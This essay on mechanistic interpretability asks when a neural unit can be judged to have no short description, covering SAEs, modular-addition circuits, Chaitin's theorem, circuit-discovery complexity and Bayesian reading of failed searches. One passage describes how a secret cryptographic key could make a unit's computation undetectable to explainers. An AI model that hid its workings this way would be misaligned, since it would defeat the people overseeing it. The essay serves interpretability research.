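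If an SAE explains 85% of the variance, like the one for Gemma 2 2b in the tests with random parts, and a linear function can predict half of its error, 7 or 8% of the variance would remain unexplained. Engels and colleagues found that this remainder contains fewer unlearned features than the predictable part, and that new SAEs trained on it do worse. The remainder may still be describable, because the test only rules out linear functions. Error that follows a simple nonlinear rule would also end up there, as would error that the SAE's own encoder introduces.

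The other half can be predictable and still be hard to describe. A linear map between vectors of 2,304 activations has 5.3 million weights, or about 85 million bits at 16 bits each. From a prediction of the error's size, we learn how much is missing on a given token, but not what is missing. The result is a good reason to keep studying the remainder, but we can infer little from it about how long the eventual description will be.

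### When several circuits fit

Suppose two neurons do exactly the same job and either one is enough. A circuit that includes only one of them is perfectly faithful, whichever one it is. With ten such pairs, there are 1,024 smallest circuits that work equally well. The evidence doesn't determine which explanation is right, a problem called *non-identifiability*. Checking completeness helps because holding one neuron of a pair at a fixed value leaves the other working, which shows that the circuit has left something out.

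Non-identifiability is easy to confuse with indescribability, since in both cases researchers fail to agree on an explanation. In terms of description length they are opposites. Consider the set of all adequate explanations within a budget of $\ell$ bits,

$$\{E : L(E) \le \ell,\ \text{Score}(E) \ge \tau\},$$

where $\tau$ is the score that counts as adequate. If the unit or behaviour is irreducible relative to that language and budget, this set is empty. If it is non-identifiable, the set contains several explanations that contradict each other. Ten explainers that return ten different accounts, all with high scores, are evidence of too many short descriptions.

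The Clock and the Pizza both predict the right answer for every pair of inputs, so we can't tell from a network's answers which one it uses. Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the output scores of one network that they had trained with constant attention, where we would expect a Pizza. The Clock formula had an $R^2$ of 0.98 and the Pizza formula 0.86. When they isolated the part of the neurons' output that comes from the absolute value, the Clock formula had 0.85 and the Pizza formula 0.99. The mechanism was a Pizza, but its output looked like a Clock's because the neurons also carry a weaker signal at twice their main frequency, which fills in the scores where the Pizza is weak.

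An experiment can often decide between explanations that predict different results. Unlike the Clock algorithm, the Pizza algorithm should fail on numbers that lie opposite each other on the circle. Zhong, Liu and colleagues reduced each network's embeddings to one circle at a time so that the other circles could not compensate. The constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the two numbers, while the ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

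Rival explanations sometimes have more in common than their authors thought. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clocks and Pizzas are two ways of carrying out one procedure. The procedure resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a whole number from 0 to 90 by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. In the network, each neuron is active only on a set of numbers that are neighbours at its frequency, like 10, 45 and 88 in the earlier example. The right answer is the number that all the sets share.

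A description at this level is shorter than either rival and doesn't require choosing between them. A vague enough description would fit every network and predict nothing, but McCracken and colleagues' version predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the size of the clock. They trained Clocks, Pizzas and networks without attention on clocks of widely varying sizes, and the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve.

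## What would justify the verdict that no short description exists

The verdict usually rests on an argument like this:

1. Good explainers looked for a short description of the unit and failed.
2. If the unit had a short description, they would have found it.
3. So it has none.

The argument is valid, so the verdict depends on whether its premises are true. Even the premise that the attempted explanation failed is uncertain until someone has ruled out an unlucky sample of examples, a weak scorer and crashed code.

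The premise that good explainers would have found a short description if one existed is usually the weaker one, and people seldom state it. Further work on the same unit can't confirm it, because it is about what they would have found if the unit had a short description. The best evidence is how often the same explainers recover descriptions that researchers planted. Every function in FIND has a description, but GPT-4 failed to describe 48% of them adequately when it ran its own experiments. It would have been a mistake to conclude from those failures that the functions were indescribable.

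A single good short description refutes the verdict that none exists, no matter who finds it or how long the search takes. No comparable finding can confirm the verdict, and for descriptions written in general-purpose languages this is a mathematical fact.

### Chaitin's theorem

The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it. In the early 1970s Gregory Chaitin proved that for any fixed, consistent set of axioms and rules strong enough to check what a program does, there is a constant $c$ such that the system can't prove $K(x) > c$ for any string $x$.

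The proof turns the system against itself:

1. Suppose the system can prove statements of the form $K(x) > L$ for values of $L$ as large as we like.
2. Write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order of length, stops at the first one that proves $K(x) > L$ for some $x$, and prints that $x$.
3. The program consists of fixed search code, say $s$ bits long, and the number $L$, which takes about $\log_2 L$ bits to write.
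4. Since $\log_2 L$ grows much more slowly than $L$, the program is eventually shorter than $L$ bits. It then prints a string that supposedly no program of that length can print.
5. The system can check the program's run, so it can prove both $K(x) > L$ and the opposite. This contradicts the assumption that it is consistent.

If the search code takes 10,000 bits and $L$ is 10,100, the whole program takes only about 10,014 bits, so the system can't prove that any string has a complexity above 10,100. But a counting argument like the one about athletes and their sports shows that nearly all million-bit strings have a complexity above 999,000. We can therefore be sure that a random million-bit string is almost incompressible, even though the system can't prove it for that string.

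This theorem doesn't apply to budgets below the constant, and a budget of 300 bits may well be below it. It also doesn't apply when every description produces its predictions within a known time, as when a fixed scorer model reads an English sentence. One could in principle check the claim "No 23-word sentence scores above 0.7 with this scorer" by trying every 23-word sequence. With a vocabulary of 8,192 words there are about $10^{90}$ of these, so the obstacle here is the amount of computation.

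### Descriptions that nobody can find

A short description can also exist but be practically impossible to find. A *pseudorandom generator* is a short program that stretches a random seed into a much longer string that looks like coin tosses. Suppose a 2,000-bit program turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits of output. The program and seed together describe the output in 2,256 bits, less than 0.25% of its length.

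Finding the short description from the output alone would require finding the seed. There are about $10^{77}$ possible seeds, and trying them all at a billion billion per second would take more than $10^{51}$ years. We don't expect a cleverer search to help, because a method that found the short description would also distinguish the generator's output from real coin tosses, which almost never have one. A generator is secure, by definition, if no efficient program can make that distinction. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, but much of cryptography assumes they do.

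A unit could scramble the last 20 tokens using a secret 256-bit key and fire when the result is a multiple of 1,000. It would fire on about one token in 1,000 with no visible pattern, and every explainer that studied its activations would fail. The verdict "no description within 300 bits" would probably be right about this unit, but "no description within 3,000 bits" would be wrong, and no feasible experiment on the activations could reveal the mistake.

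Reading the weights might reveal the key, but it might not. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) note in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that, in the worst case, someone can use cryptography to obscure how a model works. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a unit, because it would have to learn from examples the very pattern that the scrambling hides. The example therefore shows that failed searches can't prove that no short description exists, but it is a poor model of a typical neuron.

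### Exhaustive search in small languages

Proof is possible when the description language is small enough to search completely. A vocabulary of 1,000 concepts has

$$\binom{1000}{3} = 166{,}167{,}000$$

sets of three. At 5 milliseconds each, a computer could score every one of them for a given unit in about ten days. If the best "A or B or C" description then had an overlap score (IoU) of 0.05, that would be the attainable score for this language and length.

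The number of formulas grows quickly as the language becomes richer. Allowing AND, OR and AND NOT, in any order, gives about 9 billion formulas of up to three concepts, which would take 17 months to check. There are $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ sets of ten concepts, and checking those would take about 40 trillion years.

The guaranteed search of La Rosa and Gilpin shows that a proof doesn't require scoring every formula. With their 1,198 concepts there are about 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts, but on average the search had to compute the exact score of only 47 per unit. (At 5 milliseconds each, all 15 billion would take about 21,000 hours, so their estimate of 400 million hours looks much too high.)

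The guarantee covers only formulas built by adding one concept at a time. "Water, unless it is both blue and indoors" has three concepts but doesn't have this form, so the search would never test it. The guaranteed search is slowest for units that no formula fits well, and La Rosa and Gilpin suggest using an ordinary search for these, since nobody needs the best formula for a unit that has no good one. That makes sense for explaining units, but proving that a unit has no good formula requires the guarantee.

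### Proving that no smaller circuit exists

A similar question about circuits is whether some set of at most 50 neurons gives the same output as the whole network. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out how hard such questions are for simple layered networks.

Deciding whether a circuit of a given size reproduces the network's behavior on a single input is NP-complete. We can quickly check a proposed set of 50 neurons by running the network, but every known method of finding such a set can take exponentially long in the worst case. If no such set exists, there is no known kind of short proof of that. The problem is even harder if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, because then even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out every input on which it might fail. Adolfi and colleagues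 prove that finding a circuit close to the minimum size is also intractable.

These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have some structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They also identify an easier problem: finding a working circuit with at least one neuron that can't be removed. A common method of circuit discovery removes components one at a time as long as the behaviour remains, and it is well suited to this easier problem. If it returns a circuit of 250 neurons, that is hardly any evidence that a circuit of 50 doesn't exist.

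Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate the difference with a toy network. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and six components. The output is the XOR of the components, written $\oplus$, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The whole network simply outputs $x_2$, and so do these three circuits:

| Components kept | Does removing any one break it? | Does removing any group break it? | Is it the smallest? |
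|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$ | Yes | No, the two copies of $x_1$ can go together | No |
| $x_1$ and $x_1 \oplus x_2$ | Yes | Yes | No |
| $x_2$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A researcher who found the circuit in the second row could test every possible removal, see the circuit fail each time, and still have twice as many components as necessary. Similarly, every clause of a long English explanation may be essential to it even though a completely different, shorter explanation exists.

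Hadad and colleagues can also prove a minimum circuit size. Suppose a network fails whenever components 3 and 8 are both missing, and also whenever 5 and 9 are both missing. Any working circuit must then contain at least one component from each pair, so it has at least two components. This reasoning requires that adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. That isn't true of the toy network, where adding $x_1$ to $x_2$ changes the output, but Hadad and colleagues prove that it holds under certain conditions.

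They tried the method on small image networks, using combinations of up to three components. In some runs, the circuit they found by removing components was the same size as the proven minimum, so no smaller circuit exists for that network and test. But proof is much slower than sampling. The whole search for a circuit in a digit-recognition network took less than a second when they tested each removal only on sampled inputs, and about ten minutes when they verified at each step that the remaining circuit agreed with the network throughout a small region around each input.

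The two kinds of check also lead to circuits of different sizes. In the digit network, the circuits found by sampling had 12.6 neurons on average, while the verified circuits had 15.8. Only 19% of the circuits found by sampling held up throughout the region.

A proven minimum depends on which inputs it covers. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives the example of a digit classifier, based on a decision tree, whose input is an image represented as 16 blocks with four possible values each. Eleven of the blocks are enough to reproduce every prediction on 510 test images, but 15 are needed to do so on all 4.3 billion possible combinations of values.

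In this case a lower bound is easy to check. If two inputs differ in only one block and get different predictions, that block is necessary, so 15 such pairs, each for a different block, prove that 15 blocks are necessary. It is harder to show that the remaining block is unnecessary, because that requires ruling out every such pair for that block. The audit that Simas describes can end with a proof, a counterexample or "no verdict". Interpretability researchers could use "no verdict" more often.

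All these proofs count components or inputs. None shows how many bits it takes to say what the components do.

### How much a failed search shows

For English descriptions of real units, the realistic aim is a probability. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the unit has a short description. Let $r$ be the explainer's recovery rate at that length, and $f$ its *false-find rate*, the share of units without a short description for which it nevertheless returns something that passes the test. After a failed search, Bayes' rule gives

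$$P(\text{short description} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

With $p$ at 50%, $r$ at 80% and $f$ at 5%, the numerator is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and the denominator is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.575. A failed search therefore lowers the probability that a short description exists from 50% to about 17%. If the explainer recovers only 30% of planted functions, the probability falls only to 42%, so the failure is weak evidence that no short description exists.

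| Probability before the search | After a failure, recovery rate 30% | Recovery rate 80% | Recovery rate 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 42% | 17% | 5% |
| 90% | 87% | 65% | 32% |

How likely a short description was to begin with matters as much as how good the explainer is. If Cammarata is right that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, and if that means they have short descriptions, then a description probably exists even when an explainer with a recovery rate of 80% fails to find one. The DECODE experts found patterns in about 55% of SAE features, and starting from that figure, the same failure would be a much stronger reason to conclude that no short description exists. Researchers who start from different probabilities can therefore reach opposite verdicts from the same experiments.

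People often try to strengthen the case that no short description exists by running more explainers. If three explainers each recover 80% of planted functions and their failures are independent, all three will miss a short description only 0.8% of the time. If all three fail, the probability that a short description exists would fall from an initial 50% to about 1%.

But language models learn from similar text and are usually given the same examples of a unit's activations, so they are likely to miss the same things. Suppose all three models find 80% of short descriptions and none of them finds the other 20%. The probability that a short description exists then stays at about 17% however many of these models fail. Measuring the whole group's recovery rate on planted functions accounts for this overlap. If the three together recover 85%, a joint failure leaves a probability of about 14%, which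 is much closer to the result for one explainer than for three independent ones.

Trying a different kind of search adds more evidence than trying another model of the same kind. An explainer that reads weights may find something that a text-based explainer misses, and a person may notice something that both miss.

### A verdict with its terms stated

The claim "This neuron is irreducibly complex" leaves out nearly everything needed to check it. The table lists what a defensible version would include, using an invented neuron as the example.

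| What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Unit | Positive activations of neuron 2,417 in layer 20 |
| Text | 10 million tokens of web pages, code and conversations, half of them kept for scoring |
| Description language | English, read by one fixed scorer model |
| Length budget | 300 bits, or about 23 words |
| Required accuracy | A correlation of at least 0.7 with the true activations |
| Required causal effect | Simulated activations repair at least half the damage from removing the neuron |
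| Best explanation found | A correlation of 0.31, repairing 18% of the damage |
| Baselines | 0.02 for shuffled explanations, 0.19 for random directions, 0.24 for a 20-entry token table |
| Recovery rate | The same explainers together recovered 102 of 120 planted functions (85%) |
| False-find rate | They found a passing explanation for 4 of 80 units whose activations had no connection to the text (5%) |
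| Alternative units | The neuron's negative activations, the 20 most similar SAE features and groups of related neurons, none of which had an adequate short description |

The best explanation easily beats a shuffled explanation, so it contains real information. But it scores only a little higher than a short table of tokens, and well below the required 0.7.

With a prior of 50%, the probability that this neuron has an adequate description within 300 bits is about 14%. Because only 120 functions were planted, the recovery rate could be off by six or seven percentage points, which puts the probability between 8% and 18%. A fair verdict would be that, on this text, neuron 2,417's positive activations probably have no English description of up to 300 bits that meets these standards. Someone with a prior of 90% would get 59% and should reject that verdict.

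The verdict doesn't extend to longer descriptions. Suppose the explainers also tried lists of up to 3,000 bits and reached a correlation of only 0.44. If they recover just 20% of planted functions at that length, their failure lowers the probability that such a list exists only from 50% to 46%. That is too little to support a conclusion, and the neuron may well follow a long but structured list.

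If one of the SAE features had turned out to have a good ten-word description, the verdict on the neuron could still be true, but it would be less interesting because the difficulty would come from the choice of unit.

Suppose somebody later notices that neuron 2,417 fires wherever the next word is likely to be a surname. If that description meets both standards, the verdict is false. The description would also show that the 120 planted functions were missing an important kind, because none of them depended on what was likely to come next. The researchers should then add such functions and measure the recovery rate again before using it for other neurons.

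This is a lot of work for one neuron, but most of it can be reused. The same planted functions, baselines and scorer can serve for thousands of units that fire at similar rates. Each unit still needs its own search and a check on fresh text.

### The argument from complex systems

Some researchers think this effort is unnecessary because we should expect short descriptions to be rare. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that neural networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through weak, nonlinear connections. They point out that meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking molecules, and that drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over another. They see no reason to expect a network's decisions to have an explanation that fits in a person's short-term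 memory.

Their most specific argument is about size. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and it seems unlikely that anyone could condense its behaviour into a kilobyte, which is about a paragraph. If that were possible, they suggest, the model itself could probably be much smaller.

A whole model seems to have no short description that a person could read, but each of its parts could still have one. Suppose a model has a million units and each has a 300-bit description. Together the descriptions take 37.5 megabytes, which is a tiny fraction of a terabyte but still around 23 million words. A description can also be short because its reader already knows a great deal. "It translates French into English" is useful to somebody who knows both languages, but nobody could build a translator from it.

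Hendrycks and Hiscott are more persuasive about edge cases. They argue that much of a model's complexity exists to handle situations that no simple rule covers, and that these are often the dangerous ones. An explanation's predictions could correlate at 0.97 with a unit's activations and still miss the rare input that matters. If a 300-bit rule has 1,000 unrelated exceptions that each take 20 bits to identify, an exact description takes more than 20,000 bits. Anyone who sets an accuracy standard should therefore say whether it applies to the average case or also to rare ones, because the same unit may be simple by one standard and not by the other.

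They also say it is only an assumption that a network reasons through specific processes that people can grasp. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, defends a similar idea, the "Explanatory View Hypothesis" that networks contain implicit explanations which people can extract and understand. The networks that learned modular addition fit this view well, but a network that has memorised unrelated facts fits it badly. We can't infer from either position what to expect of a particular neuron, so at most they affect our starting probability.

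### The no-coincidence conjecture

A more optimistic argument comes from mathematics. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would feel sure there was a reason. The mathematician Timothy Gowers generalized this intuition into the principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* proposes a version precise enough to be true or false.

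It concerns reversible circuits, which turn each string of $3n$ bits into a different string of the same length. Consider all the inputs that end in $n$ zeros. The coincidence is that none of their outputs also ends in $n$ zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ such inputs, and if the circuit behaved randomly, each output would end in $n$ zeros with probability $2^{-n}$. The chance that none of them does is about

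$$(1 - 2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n = 10$, we would expect about 1,024 such outputs, and the chance of getting none is around 1 in $10^{445}$. Some circuits do produce none because of their structure. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones.

The conjecture is that there is an efficient checking program that takes a circuit and a proposed explanation. For every circuit with the property, the program accepts some explanation whose length is polynomial in the size of the circuit, but for 99% of random circuits it accepts none. If the 99% were replaced with 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most experts doubt.

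Behaviour counts as a coincidence only if it is still surprising after we account for how many possibilities we could have picked out. Hilton, also of the Alignment Research Center, suggests counting the bits needed to specify the possibility. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance, about ten will come true by luck and need no explanation. Similarly, if an explainer tries 1,000 descriptions and each has a 1% chance of passing a test by luck, we should expect about ten worthless descriptions to pass.

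Dunbar and Aaronson look for a neural network version of the conjecture. They first need random networks that behave like random functions, since otherwise a striking property might not be a coincidence. Under standard approximations for wide networks, they find that whether random networks behave this way depends on the neurons' activation function. With a function that averages zero on normally distributed inputs, such as tanh, the correlation between the outputs for two different inputs shrinks exponentially with depth. With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the correlation doesn't shrink to zero unless one subtracts about 0.4 from the function's output. They don't settle whether the conjecture is true, but they say that if it is false, inscrutable circuits can be common and we should expect to find them inside AI models.

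Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't guarantee compact descriptions. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* allows an explanation to be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, because an algorithm will read it. The paper also allows for facts that have no deeper reason. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits depends only on the first ten and outputs 1 for 502 of their 1,024 combinations. An explanation should include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter. But 502 is well within the normal variation around 512, so there is nothing more to explain, and the only way to learn the number is to count.

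A unit can therefore satisfy the conjecture and still have no description of 300 bits or fewer. The conjecture contradicts only the stronger claim that a network can do something remarkable for no reason.

The Alignment Research Center also distinguishes explanations that exist from explanations that someone can find. In one version of its research goal, an explaining algorithm gets the same random numbers as the training algorithm and about as much computing time, so it can build the explanation while the network learns. That would help with the unit that scrambles tokens using a secret key, because an explainer running when somebody inserted the key could record it, whereas finding it afterwards may be hopeless.

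### Usefulness without a verdict

Many researchers care less about whether a short description exists than about what they can do with the descriptions they have. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count success on practical tasks, such as removing knowledge from a model or building more reliable classifiers, as part of a good explanation's "fruitfulness". Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend *representation engineering*, in which researchers work with patterns of activity across many neurons to try to control properties such as honesty, without explaining each neuron.

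An incomplete explanation can also be valuable. The Alignment Research Center imagines a detector that reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If an explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of all three is $10^{-18}$. Estimating that probability by running the model on random inputs would take about $10^{18}$ runs, while estimating each condition's probability separately would take about 3 million in total. The separate estimates don't require knowing whether the neurons behind each condition have short descriptions.

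This attitude seems sensible for much everyday work. A researcher who needs a detector for harmful text and can't explain one neuron should try another or train a classifier.

The verdict matters more when it determines what to do next. Kim and colleagues concluded that most failures on SAE features come from the SAE, so retraining it would help more than improving the explainer. That advice is good only if the unexplained features lack short descriptions, and a team could waste months following it if they don't. The verdict also matters when a developer argues that a model is safe because researchers studied its unexplained units and found nothing. Recovery rates of 30% and 95% would support very different conclusions, so the developer should have to report the rate.
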